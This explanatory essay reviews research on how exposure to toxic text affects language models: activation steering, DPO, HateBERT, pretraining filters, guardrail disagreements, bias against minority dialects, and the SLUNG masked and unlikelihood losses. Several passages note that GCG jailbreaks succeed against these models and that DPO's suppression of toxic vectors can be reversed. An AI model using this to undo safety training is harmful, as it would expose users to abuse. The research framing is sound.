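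The strength labels may also be misleading, because the size of the push depends on σ. This is probably larger in a model trained on a lot of abuse, so "strong" could mean a bigger push for the 4chan model than for the clean one. It is fairer to compare the models at a similar loss. With medium steering, the 4chan model had a loss of 2.85, close to the clean model's 2.88 with strong steering. At those settings, the 4chan model still had a much lower toxicity score on ToxiGen (8.19 against 19.82), but it lost its advantage on RealToxicityPrompts (14.28 against 13.33).

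Light steering helped on both datasets. The 4chan model reached 20.09 on RealToxicityPrompts at a loss of 2.65, while the clean model reached about the same score only at a loss of 2.72. The gain was much larger on ToxiGen, possibly because Li and colleagues had fitted their probes to ToxiGen texts. If the steering directions came from those probes, as their account suggests, ToxiGen prompts are a favourable test.

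The prompting results are interesting because they needed no access to activations. A short instruction to be respectful cut the 4chan model's score on RealToxicityPrompts from 46.08 to 24.84 at no measurable cost, and did almost nothing for the clean model. One explanation is that the model had trained on two very different sources and used the prompt to tell which one it was continuing. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, describe this process mathematically:

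p(next token | context) = Σ_f p(next token | context, f) × p(f | context)

The sum runs over possible sources *f*, such as Wikipedia or Reddit. A polite instruction lowers the probability that the text comes from a source like 4chan, which makes abuse less likely. This can't be the whole explanation, because switching to "C4 mode" should only make the 4chan model about as toxic as the clean one, but the 4chan model ended up less toxic. Castillo and colleagues also point out that whoever writes the context can undo any control that works this way by shifting the probabilities back.

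Above a 10% share of 4chan posts, steering helped less and the steered models became more toxic again, although even at 25% they were still less toxic than the clean model. The toy experiment does not predict this rebound. Perhaps the added 4chan text increased the models' tendency to write abuse faster than it improved the steering direction. Li and colleagues limit their claim that 10% is the best share to models and datasets as small as theirs. They also chose it after seeing the steering results, which probably makes the comparison in the table slightly too favourable.

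### Fine-tuning and preference training

Most developers don't rely on activation steering, and Castillo and colleagues cite the AxBench benchmark, on which steering vectors did worse than simple prompting and fine-tuning. So it helps that Li and colleagues also tried two standard forms of post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on examples of good answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it on pairs of answers, making the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one.

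| 4chan share | SFT, ToxiGen | SFT, RealToxicityPrompts | DPO, ToxiGen | DPO, RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.27 | 28.00 | 38.86 | 29.67 |
| 5% | 38.40 | 26.21 | 33.91 | 19.85 |
| 10% | 37.62 | 25.78 | 27.45 | 13.02 |
| 15% | 37.45 | 25.81 | 26.88 | 13.19 |
| 20% | 38.20 | 26.39 | 29.34 | 15.97 |

The differences are large for DPO, but for SFT they are so small that retraining the models might change their order. For DPO with 10% 4chan data, the score on RealToxicityPrompts was less than half the clean model's, and the loss rose only from 2.71 to 2.73. This was slightly better than medium steering, which scored 14.28 at a loss of 2.85. The rebound appears here too, though the lowest score on ToxiGen came at a 15% share.

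The DPO result is probably the most useful one for a developer. DPO is a common training method, and the result appears in both datasets and doesn't depend on probes fitted to one of them. However, it comes from models of only one size and relies on Perspective's ratings.

### Teaching everything and suppressing it later

These results support training the model on both toxic and clean text so that it learns what toxicity is, then using post-training to stop it from writing toxic text. Longpre and colleagues had already recommended prioritizing recognition during pretraining. Li and colleagues add a stronger argument, that exposure to toxic text can make post-training better at suppressing it.

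Li and colleagues were partly inspired by *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024), which studied what DPO does inside GPT-2 medium. Some of that model's parameters form vectors that make toxic words more likely when active. DPO cut the toxicity of the model's output from 0.453 to 0.208 on a set of difficult prompts, but it left those vectors almost unchanged. The model had learned small adjustments, spread over many layers, that kept its activations away from the regions that trigger those vectors. Li and colleagues reasoned that if post-training only bypasses the ability to write toxic text, a developer might as well give the model a thorough knowledge of toxicity in the first place.

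The same finding is also the best argument against the policy. Lee and colleagues could easily reactivate the toxic vectors and undo the effect of DPO. On a larger scale, Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that directions extracted early in pretraining could still steer OLMo-3 towards evil or rude answers after all of its post-training. Deleting the ability afterwards also seems difficult. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) reports that an existing unlearning method worked poorly when adapted to toxicity, and attributes this to toxicity being spread across many layers. Wang and colleagues object to training on everything because the model learns to write the harmful text and depends on a brittle safeguard to hold it back.

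Li and colleagues tested their own models with GCG, an automated attack that uses a model's internals to find prompts that make it produce harmful answers. Without steering, the attack succeeded on 80% of 200 prompts against the clean model and 82% against the model with 10% 4chan. High rates are unsurprising because neither model had been through post-training, but they show that better recognition gave no protection by itself. Strong steering reduced the rates to 46% and 38.5%. That difference of 15 prompts could be chance, and the lower rate comes from the setting that badly damaged the model's language.

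If a developer publishes the model's parameters, anyone who runs the model can leave the steering out. Without steering, the model scores 46.08 on RealToxicityPrompts, compared with 31.15 for a model trained only on clean text. Full exposure is easier to defend for a company that keeps the parameters private and controls how the model runs.

Another option is to suppress toxic text during training. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) estimates which training tokens contribute most to a model's toxic output and reduces their influence. It reports up to three times less toxicity than methods such as DPO. Li and colleagues' experiment can't show whether this would be better than exposing a model to toxic text and suppressing its toxic output afterward, because every model they trained on 4chan learned to predict the posts as well as read them.

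## What moderation models need from their training data

Longpre, Li and their colleagues pretrained general-purpose models from scratch, but a developer who mainly wants a moderator can fine-tune an existing model on labelled examples of abuse. If that works well enough, gaps in the pretraining data matter much less. Longpre and colleagues' filtered models still lagged after a long round of such fine-tuning, though usually by only a small margin. Researchers who build moderation systems have tried this fine-tuning both with and without extra exposure to abuse.

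### Retraining BERT on banned Reddit communities

Google trained BERT (2018) on books and English Wikipedia, which contain little online abuse. The model learned to predict hidden words in a passage from the words on both sides. In *HateBERT*, Caselli, Basile and colleagues (2021) continued this training on comments from Reddit communities that the site had banned for offensive, abusive or hateful content. They collected about 1.5 million comments from 2012 to 2015, or 43.8 million tokens, and trained on nearly all of them 100 times. Only about 17% of the comments contained a word from their list of offensive terms, so a lot of the training text had no obvious insult in it.

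The researchers then fine-tuned plain BERT and HateBERT in the same way on three sets of labelled tweets. The scores are macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless tweets), averaged over five runs.

| Test | What counts as harmful | BERT | HateBERT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval 2019 | Profanity or a targeted offence | 0.803 | 0.809 | 0.006 |
| AbusEval | Insults aimed at a person or group | 0.727 | 0.765 | 0.038 |
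| HatEval | Hate speech against migrants or women | 0.480 | 0.516 | 0.036 |

The standard deviation between runs was 0.006 to 0.008, so the OffensEval gain could easily be due to chance, but the other two gains are too large to be easily explained that way.

OffensEval and AbusEval contain the same 14,100 tweets with different labels. On OffensEval, plain BERT needed only about 13,000 labelled tweets to spot offensive language nearly as well as HateBERT did. HateBERT's advantage appeared on AbusEval, where the model had to separate an attack on someone from mere swearing. AbusEval also has fewer harmful examples in its training set (2,749, against 4,400 in OffensEval), which probably makes knowledge from earlier training more valuable.

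HateBERT also became more likely to produce abuse. Caselli and colleagues gave both models the words "Women are" followed by a blank. Plain BERT's top three guesses were "excluded", "encouraged" and "included", while HateBERT's were all insults about intelligence.

As Caselli and colleagues acknowledge, the retraining exposed the model to both more abuse and more social-media language. A model retrained on ordinary Reddit comments might have improved on these tests too. Masud, Khan and colleagues (2024) come close to this comparison in *Probing Critical Learning Dynamics of PLMs for Hate Speech Detection*, where they tested HateBERT against BERTweet, which was trained on 850 million tweets. When they trained one layer of each model at a time and kept the best result, BERTweet beat HateBERT on six of seven datasets. HateBERT beat plain BERT by at most 1.4 points, and by only 0.4 points on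 the OffensEval tweets. Plain BERT also matched HateBERT in several tests when it had a larger classifier on top.

BERTweet's result suggests that much of HateBERT's advantage came from familiarity with informal writing, which a model can gain without training on text from banned communities. But BERTweet is an imperfect control, because it trained on far more text and ordinary tweets contain plenty of abuse. Differences this small are also hard to trust. Masud and colleagues found that changing only the random seeds moved plain BERT's score on the OffensEval tweets from 0.647 to 0.731 when they trained just the classifier on top.

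HateBERT's largest gain over plain BERT in their results was on DynaHate, the dataset where filtering most hurt Longpre and colleagues' models. But its second largest gain, 1.0 point, was on ToxiGen, where filtering had made little difference.

Labelled examples teach a model about only one kind of abuse. Masud and colleagues' best BERTweet classifier for the OffensEval tweets scored 0.817 on that dataset and 0.491 on DynaHate. Their best one for DynaHate scored 0.783 on that dataset and 0.520 on the OffensEval tweets. Random guessing would score roughly 0.5, so both classifiers were almost useless on the dataset they hadn't trained on.

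Extra exposure to abusive text helps a model transfer between datasets only a little. In Caselli and colleagues' own transfer tests, HateBERT did better than plain BERT in four of six pairings of datasets. The two exceptions came after fine-tuning on HatEval, whose labels cover only hate against migrants and women. HateBERT then scored 0.543 on OffensEval, compared with 0.572 for plain BERT, and 0.555 on AbusEval, compared with 0.590.

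### What developers remove before training

When Meta prepared the pretraining data for Llama 2 in 2023, it chose not to scrub toxic text, partly because a model trained on unfiltered data might do better at tasks such as hate speech detection after fine-tuning. It also wanted to avoid accidentally removing some demographic groups from the data, and it had observed that models trained on less aggressively filtered data needed fewer examples in safety training. Meta accepted that Llama 2 would need further safety work before deployment.

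The choice may have mattered less than it seems, because Meta found little toxic text to remove. It scored a sample of the data with a HateBERT classifier fine-tuned on ToxiGen, and only about 0.2% of documents scored 0.5 or more. However, Meta scored each line separately and averaged the results, so a long page with a few toxic lines would still have scored below 0.5.

Developers who do filter their training data often target pornography more than hate. *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) describes three common methods. Llama 3's developers blocked web addresses on a blacklist, the creators of C4 used a list of obscene words, and others used classifiers. DeepMind filtered Gopher's data with Google SafeSearch, which mainly catches pornography. Dolma, the open corpus behind OLMo, is an exception because its developers used classifiers for both hate and sexual content.

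More recent practice looks similar. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the AI company Reflection prepared data for Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. Reflection removed sexual and similar "not safe for work" material and sensitive personal information, and it plans to add filters for individual harms. A base model that its developer calls filtered may therefore have been trained on a great deal of hate speech.

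This makes it hard to draw conclusions from a filtered model that moderates well. After safety training, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests in Reflection's tests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones, so it had learned to tell them apart reasonably well. But its pretraining filters did not specifically target most of those harms. Refusing a request also differs from classifying a comment, since a model can recognize a request as harmful and still comply.

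Model size also affects the result. Reflection enlarged the model it used for safety training from 100 to 501 billion parameters while keeping the data and method the same. Refusals of harmless requests fell by almost half, but the larger model also handled slightly fewer harmful requests correctly. A weakness that seems to come from a lack of exposure to harmful text may be partly due to limited capacity, especially in the small models that most of the controlled experiments used.

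Reflection also uses a form of context-only text in its safety training. Some training conversations contain harmful material in the earlier turns, but Reflection trains the model only on the last turn, where it recovers and refuses. This training is meant to teach refusal, so it provides no evidence about detecting abuse, but it shows that the technique is practical in a very large model.

Purpose-built moderation models are a more direct test of whether later training is enough. One example is Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, which comes in versions with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. *SalamahBench* (2026), a study of safety in Arabic language models, describes two variants. One writes out its judgment, labeling a text safe, unsafe or controversial and naming the type of harm. "Controversial" covers cases that depend on context or on the policy in force. When the text is a chatbot's answer, this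 variant also reports whether the chatbot refused. The other variant adds two small classifiers to the model and judges a response token by token while a chatbot is still writing it.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) reports state-of-the-art results for classifying both prompts and responses in English, Chinese and other languages. These results show that fine-tuning can turn a general model into a strong moderator. They would be evidence against needing harmful text in pretraining only if the base model had read very little of it. Even then, a comparison with rival moderators would not show whether the same fine-tuning would have worked better on a base model that had read more harmful text.

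A developer can also train a separate moderator on abusive text and train the main model on filtered data. HateBERT, a version of BERT with about 110 million parameters, is not designed to write long passages, so training it on abuse carries little risk. The approach is less suitable for systems such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which must be capable language models because they have to read a written policy and reason about it. Training such a model on abusive text would give it practice at writing abuse, which the developer wanted to avoid.

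### Disagreements between filters and guardrails

A pretraining filter is also a moderator, and its mistakes affect what text the next model is trained on. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four filters and three guardrails on the same sentences from Common Crawl. The filters were C4's obscenity list, the HateBase list of slurs, Dolma's toxicity classifier and HateBERT. The guardrails, which are moderation models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs, were Meta's Llama Guard 3, MD-Judge and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. Of the sentences, 72,659 were flagged by at least one filter, and another 257,210 were flagged by none.

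Stranisci and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two systems agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. C4's word list had a kappa of about 0.50 with both Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge, and 0.25 with Llama Guard. The other three filters agreed only weakly with any guardrail. Somewhat surprisingly, a plain word list agreed more with the guardrails than a trained classifier such as HateBERT did. The guardrails did not agree especially well with each other either. Kappa was 0.60 between Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge, but Llama Guard's kappa was only 0.30 with Qwen3Guard and 0.34 with MD-Judge.

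Different definitions of harm explain part of this. The guardrails classified between 1.5% and 4.2% of the unflagged sentences as unsafe. More than two thirds of Llama Guard's unsafe labels were for intellectual property or privacy, which none of the filters cover. But MD-Judge placed 2,948 of the unflagged sentences in its category for toxicity and harmful representation, which overlaps with what three of the filters are supposed to catch. If even some of those labels are correct, abusive text gets past every filter in the study.

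Two linguistics students then judged 500 sentences. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. Stranisci and colleagues chose extra sentences on which the systems disagreed, so these figures are not error rates for the web as a whole. The students also weighed the harm of removing a text against the harm of keeping it, while a guardrail judges whether a chatbot message is safe. The students agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.46).

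The individual cases are easier to assess. Dolma's classifier flagged a description of someone scraping and examining a wart, and Qwen3Guard called it controversial. Some of the systems flagged a sentence, apparently from a review, that praises two characters, a lesbian and a drag queen. All three guardrails, but none of the filters, flagged a sentence accusing the Democratic Party of using asylum to bring in voters. One student objected that removing it would lose a political point of view. Arnett and colleagues give a simpler example from historical newspapers, where a word on a common obscenity list always referred to female dogs or other animals.

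Stranisci and colleagues also compared how often the systems flagged different groups:

| System | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

The gaps are large and go the same way in all four systems. But the percentages cover only sentences that at least one filter had flagged, so they don't mean that the word list would remove three quarters of all web text about transgender people. The comparison also doesn't control for what the sentences are about. Sexual advertising often mentions women and transgender people, and several of the study's examples are escort advertisements, so some of the extra flags may be correct. Central Americans had the highest rate, 99.3% on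 the word list, a figure so extreme that it may well come from one type of page or one ambiguous word.

### Text by and about minority groups

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, measured how filtering training text affected models' knowledge of different groups. They removed pages from C4 with Perspective scores above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05 and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on each version. Their copy of C4 had already been filtered with the obscenity list, so the 0.2 threshold kept 85% of it, while the 0.05 threshold kept only 22%.

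With the strictest filter, the share of toxic prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 87% to 41%. Recognition also got worse. When Welbl and colleagues fitted a linear probe for toxicity to each model, the F1 score was 0.78 for the unfiltered model and 0.73 for the strictly filtered one, a drop they called modest. The change is in the same direction as in Longpre and colleagues' later results, though here too the filter had removed a great deal of ordinary text from the training data.

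Welbl and colleagues also trained a smaller model on unfiltered C4, which helps to separate a general drop in ability from a drop specific to toxic text. The figures below are the average loss per token on web pages that none of the models had trained on.

| Model | Least toxic pages | Most toxic pages |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters, unfiltered | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| 1.4 billion parameters, strictest filter | 2.47 | 3.52 |
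| 417 million parameters, unfiltered | 2.55 | 2.91 |

The filtered model predicted harmless pages slightly better than the small one did but toxic pages far worse, so general weakness can't explain its poor predictions on toxic pages. A high loss on those pages means the model is unlikely to write such text, which was part of the filter's purpose. The high loss is weaker evidence that the model would fail to recognize such text when reading it.

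Filtering also made the model worse at predicting harmless text about minorities. Before filtering, the model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors equally well, but afterward its loss rose more on the sentences about women. Among ethnic groups, loss rose most on sentences about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best. Loss also rose more on tweets in African-American English than on tweets in what the researchers call White-aligned English. The unfiltered model already had a higher loss on African-American English (5.53 against 4.77), probably because only 0.07% of C4 documents are written in it.

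In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), Xu, Pathak and colleagues found a similar pattern with methods that developers apply after pretraining. They measured GPT-2's perplexity, which doubles when the typical probability of the correct next token halves. One steering method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. Crowdworkers also found that the detoxified models wrote worse continuations of prompts in African-American English and often changed the subject.

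Xu and colleagues blame the labelled data used by all the methods they tested. Annotators who don't know African-American English often mistake it for abuse, and real abuse often names minorities, so a classifier learns to associate both the dialect and mentions of minorities with toxicity. A pretraining filter built on such a classifier would have the same problem. Welbl and colleagues saw a sign of this in their strictly filtered model. About 30% of its continuations that Perspective scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay", and human raters found that most of the very high-scoring continuations were not toxic at all.

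These gaps in knowledge could plausibly lead a moderator to misread a particular group, but neither research team tested this. They measured how well models predict and continue text from different groups, and Welbl and colleagues' F1 score covers toxicity in general.

Suppose 1,000 pages contain a slur that some members of the targeted group have reclaimed. On 600 of them it is used as abuse, and on the other 400 people use it among friends, quote it or report on it. Filtering by word list would remove all 1,000 pages, so the model would have to learn about the slur from the labelled examples in fine-tuning. If 90% of the examples that contain it are labelled "harmful", the model can classify 90% of them correctly by treating the word itself as proof of harm. Having read nothing that would teach it otherwise, it would then flag the people who reclaimed the word.

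A toxicity classifier could have the opposite effect. If it removes 90% of the abusive pages and half of the harmless ones, 60 abusive pages and 200 harmless pages remain. Most of the model's training examples of the slur would then be harmless, so it might miss real attacks. The choice of filter could therefore make a moderation model too strict or too lenient about the same word.

A filter may well remove counter-speech, which answers or condemns hate, when it quotes the hateful remark it rejects. The model then loses an example in which the surrounding text shows what the remark means and why people object to it. Gligorić and colleagues found that language models confuse quoting hate with expressing it, but they did not trace this error to missing pretraining text. A model that predicts African-American English poorly may also have to judge text in that dialect by single words that look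 offensive out of context.

A developer could test all of this by giving a filtered and an unfiltered base model the same moderation fine-tuning, then counting false alarms separately for reclaimed slurs, counter-speech and dialect. Separate counts are needed because these texts make up a small part of most test sets, so a moderator can get many of them wrong with little effect on its average score.

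## How a model can learn from words it is never trained to predict

HateBERT and the models that Li and colleagues trained on 4chan learned to write abuse as well as understand it, because they were trained to predict the abusive words and not only to use them as context. Wang and colleagues designed SLUNG (Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate) to teach a model only to understand such words, by changing the loss on them.

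### The SLUNG loss

A classifier first labels every token in a document as high-risk or low-risk. Training then minimizes

L(θ, X) = −Σ_i [ l_i · f_θ(x_i | x_<i) + (1 − l_i) · log p_θ(x_i | x_<i) ]

- X is the document, x_i is its *i*-th token, and x_<i stands for all the tokens before that one.
- l_i is the token's label: 1 for high-risk, 0 for low-risk.
- θ stands for the model's parameters, and p_θ(x_i | x_<i) is the probability the model gives to the token that actually came next.
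- f_θ is a substitute function for high-risk tokens.

At each token, the label switches off one of the two terms, so low-risk tokens keep the ordinary next-token loss and high-risk tokens get the substitute, f. Wang and colleagues tried two versions of f. Masked SLUNG sets f to 0, so the token adds nothing to the loss. Unlikelihood SLUNG sets f to log(1 − p), where p is the probability the model assigns to the token, so the loss grows as p rises.

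Both substitutes are older than SLUNG. Researchers introduced the unlikelihood loss in 2019, mainly to stop models from repeating themselves. *Empirical Evaluation of Loss Masking to Selectively Prevent Memorization* (Kosireddy and Lucas, 2025) traces masking to Llama 2, whose developers used it to teach the model to answer questions without learning to write them. To make training more efficient, Rho-1 (2024) compared each token's loss with that of a reference model and trained only on the tokens where there seemed to be most left to learn. The "goldfish loss", also from 2024, skips tokens at random so that a model cannot memorize long passages word for word. SLUNG instead chooses tokens by how risky they would be to write.

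### One sentence under three losses

In the sentence "He called them vermin and moderators removed the post", "vermin" stands for a slur that the classifier has labelled high-risk. Suppose the model gives "vermin" a probability of 0.02 after "He called them".

The model gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The gradient on a logit is the rate at which the loss changes as the logit rises. A training step raises the logit when the gradient is negative and lowers it when the gradient is positive. Because a token's probability p rises with its logit at the rate p(1 − p), the gradient on that logit is −(1 − p) for the ordinary loss and p for the unlikelihood loss.

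| Treatment of "vermin" | Loss | Gradient on its logit | Effect of a training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −log 0.02 = 3.91 | −0.98 | Makes the word more likely here |
| Masked | 0 | 0 | No direct push either way |
| Unlikelihood | −log 0.98 = 0.02 | +0.02 | Makes the word slightly less likely |

The unlikelihood push is 49 times weaker than the ordinary one because the model already rarely writes this word here. At a probability of 0.5, the two would be equally strong.

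This is a problem when the labels cover more than single words, because much of the penalty then falls on ordinary grammar. In their toxicity experiments, Wang and colleagues used a classifier that scores whole sentences, so every word in a flagged sentence is high-risk. In "People like you should be run out of this town", the model might give "of" a probability of 0.8 after "run out". The unlikelihood loss on "of" is then 1.61 and its gradient +0.80, which is 40 times the push against "vermin". Masking avoids this because it pushes on neither word.

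### How later words train the model to read earlier ones

The loss on "vermin" comes from the model's activations at the word before it, "them". Masking removes only that loss. The model still uses its activations at "vermin" to predict the next word, "and", and can draw on them through attention to predict every word after that.

After "moderators", the model has to predict what the moderators did. They might have praised, pinned or removed the post. Training lowers the loss on "removed" by adjusting the parameters so that the model draws more on the activations at "vermin", and so that those activations represent the word more clearly as an insult.

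Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, separate these training signals by treating the model as if it had its own copy of the parameters at each position:

gradient = Σ_i Σ_{j ≥ i} ∂ℓ_j / ∂θ_i

Here θ_i is the copy used at position *i*, and ℓ_j is the loss on the prediction made at position *j*. The terms with j = i train a position to predict the next word, while those with j > i train it to compute information that helps later predictions. Masked SLUNG deletes every term whose loss is for predicting a high-risk token. In a flagged passage of several words, only the last word comes right before a harmless one, so only the j > i terms train the other positions.

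Those terms contribute little in small models. Wu and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters without them, and its loss was 3.40, compared with 3.28 after ordinary training. A model that could not use earlier words at all had a loss of 5.33, so the model trained without the terms kept about 94% of the benefit of context. Most of the useful information a position can pass on seems to be information the model computes there anyway to predict the next word.

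This is somewhat discouraging for masking, which removes the stronger signal inside a flagged passage and keeps the weaker one. But the model does not have to learn to read the passage from scratch, because the same parameters also process the ordinary English in the corpus. The j > i terms also mattered more in larger models, up to the 2.8 billion parameters that Wu and colleagues tested. In an artificial task that small networks could solve only by preparing a calculation in advance, ordinary training succeeded, while training without those terms failed almost completely. The signal from these terms may therefore be much stronger where a model cannot predict later words without reading earlier ones carefully.

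Kosireddy and Lucas showed the effect directly, in a much simpler case than abuse. They inserted the odd phrase "milk represent particular" into 100 emails, added a fixed watermark sentence to the end of each, and fine-tuned a small GPT-2 on them. When they masked the phrase, the model still wrote the watermark in 89% of samples that began with the phrase, compared with 75% without masking. It had learned what the phrase led to without being trained to predict the phrase itself. Given an empty prompt, the masked model wrote the phrase in none of 100 samples, while the unmasked model wrote it in 6%.

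In a second test, the masked text was an invented email signature. Given the first two lines, the unmasked model completed the signature every time and the masked model never did. These are strong results, but a fixed phrase followed by a fixed sentence is about the easiest dependence a model could learn. Understanding an insult from people's varied reactions to it is much harder. Also, a model that never produced the phrase in 100 samples could still produce it up to about 3% of the time.

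Masking a word also doesn't guarantee that its probability stays the same. The gradient on its logit is zero, but training on other words still changes the parameters that the logit depends on. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) studied patients' names that appeared in the inputs of medical training examples but never in the answers. Fine-tuned models gave those names higher probabilities than before. Given a name's first letter, Llama 3.2 1B completed 91 names correctly after fine-tuning, up from 25, although both totals covered only 15 different names. The number fell from 83 to 48 for Llama 3.1 8B. If the training loss left out the inputs, as it often does in this kind of fine-tuning, a model can gain some ability to write a text from only reading it. The mixed results suggest that the effect is small,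 but a developer should measure it.

### What the surrounding text has to provide

The model learns from a masked word only what helps it predict later, unmasked words. Suppose the report had continued "He called them vermin. The match starts at eight." The insult doesn't help the model predict the time of the match, so the model gets almost no practice in reading it and may even learn to ignore it.

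Fine-tuning experiments at OpenAI show how closely learning follows the prediction task. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) trained models to rewrite emails and include a secret four-digit code in their answers. The loss never covered the input, and the two setups differed only in whether the input also contained the code. Models that saw the code in the input learned to copy it and could not recall it when it was removed, even after many repetitions. When the input hid the code, the models had to link it to the sender and the rest of the email, and they memorized it. For harmful text, this suggests that a reply such as "I reported this" teaches less than "Calling refugees vermin is how people justify driving them out", which a model can hardly predict without working out whom the insult was aimed at and why it matters.

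If a reply quotes the insult and the classifier misses the quotation, the model is trained to predict the quoted insult and learns to copy it from the masked passage above.

Word order also matters, because this kind of language model predicts each word only from the words before it. A harmful word can therefore help predict only the words that follow. In "Moderators removed a post that called them vermin", the explanation comes before the insult, so if "vermin" is masked and nothing follows it, the model gets no practice in reading the word. Similarly, a moderator's note at the bottom of a page can teach the model to read the harmful words above it, but a content warning at the top can't.

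If a document is harmful from start to finish, every label is 1, so the masked loss and its gradient are zero everywhere. Training on the document uses computation but doesn't change the model, so masking has the same effect as deletion. Unlikelihood would still teach the model to avoid the document's words, but there would be no harmless words that the model could learn to predict better by understanding the harmful ones. Masking should therefore work better on arguments, news reports and moderated threads than on a manifesto or a page of slurs. A developer could make entirely harmful documents more useful by adding comments after them, though the model would then learn about the harm from whoever wrote the comments.

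### The cost of a wrong label

All of this depends on a classifier, and toxicity classifiers make many mistakes. The same mistake has different consequences under each treatment.

| Treatment | A harmless sentence wrongly flagged | A harmful sentence missed |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the sentence | The model neither reads it nor learns to write it, and later sentences may lose their sense | The model learns to write it |
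| Masking | The model reads it but gets no practice in writing it | The model learns to write it, often with other abuse in view |
| Unlikelihood | The model reads it and learns to avoid writing it | The same as under masking |

Masking is the least damaging mistake to make with a harmless sentence. Removing a whole document because of one flagged sentence would do far more damage, since it also removes the correctly labelled sentences. In their work on medical text, Rathi and Radford found that, for the same loss of medical ability, acting on individual tokens did less damage to related knowledge of biology than removing documents.

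Unlikelihood has the worst side effects, because it trains the model against normal language. Classifiers tend to flag harmless sentences that mention minorities, so a model trained this way could learn to avoid writing about gay people or Muslims in ordinary contexts. Wang and colleagues found that penalizing doubtful sentences slightly damaged the model, so they applied unlikelihood only to sentences with a toxicity score above 0.99, while they masked every sentence above 0.0001. Even with the higher threshold, the unlikelihood model predicted harmless Reddit text a little worse than the masked one did, with a perplexity of 17.9 against 17.1.

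No treatment helps with harmful sentences that the classifier misses, and SLUNG may make the effects of some of them worse. A thread might contain a crude insult, which the classifier flags, followed by a sarcastic one, which it misses. If the developer deletes the crude insult, the model learns to write the sarcastic one after the harmless text that remains. If the developer masks the crude insult instead, the model learns to write the sarcastic one as a response to abuse. Masking many such insults could teach the model to answer abuse with subtler abuse, and a test with mostly harmless prompts might not reveal this habit.

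A low threshold reduces these misses, and it is practical under masking because false alarms do little harm. Rathi and Radford tried increasingly aggressive thresholds with masking. More aggressive filtering gave a better balance between lost and kept abilities if the model was large enough, but it made models worse at everything. They also flipped labels at random to test how much label quality matters. Their best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. Flipping one label in ten raises that to about 19% (0.11 × 0.9 + 0.89 × 0.1), and in this range even small increases in error made filtering much less effective at suppressing medical ability. Real classifier errors are not random, so the effect for toxicity could be smaller or larger.

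### Separating the two roles with corrupted words

SLUNG relies on the assumption that a token's effect as a target and its effect as context can come apart. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, tested this by replacing about 10% of the words in ordinary training text. They gave the model two versions of each text, one to read and one to predict:

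L = −Σ_i log p_θ(y_i | c_<i)

Here *c* is the text the model reads and *y* is the text it has to predict. In normal training they are the same. Yuan and colleagues put the wrong words only in *y*, only in *c*, or in both, and measured the damage as the rise in loss on clean text the model had not seen.

There were two kinds of wrong word, random and predictable. In the sentence "The nurse took his pulse and counted sixty beats", a random replacement for "pulse" might be "gravel". A predictable replacement, which a small language model picks from its 10th to 50th most likely candidates, might be "coat". "Coat" is natural after "The nurse took his", but it makes the rest of the sentence puzzling.

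In GPT-2-large, predictable and random words did similar damage when they appeared in both the context and the targets. The predictable words did less damage than the random ones as targets, but more as context. Perhaps a model can learn to ignore a word as strange as "gravel" but be misled by "coat", which looks reliable. The reversal also appeared in SmolLM2 models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters and in already pretrained Qwen3 models. Yuan and colleagues ran two settings three times each with different seeds, and the reversal held every time. This is good evidence that a token's roles as target and as context are distinct, and that its own loss is a poor guide to its effect as context.

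Yuan and colleagues then tried to repair the damage from predictable words that were in both texts. They gave the training procedure the exact positions of the wrong words, which no real classifier could do, and compared two remedies. The first was the loss mask that SLUNG uses. The second was a reliability flag, a small learned vector added to the model's input at each wrong word:

input at position *i* = e(z_i) + s · r_m

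Here e(z_i) is the usual vector for the token z_i, and r_m is one of two learned vectors, one for reliable words and one for unreliable words. The constant *s*, set to 0.5, controls the strength of this flag. The model was still trained to predict the wrong words, but the flag let it tell them from the others when it used them as context.

| Remedy | Damage recovered, GPT-2 | Damage recovered, SmolLM2 |
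|---|---|---|
| Masking the loss on wrong words | −13% | −0.3% |
| Flagging wrong words in the input | 39% | 41% |

A recovery of 100% would mean the model did as well as one trained on clean text, and a negative figure means the remedy made the model worse. Flagging randomly chosen words instead recovered −1% in GPT-2, so the benefit came from marking which words were wrong.

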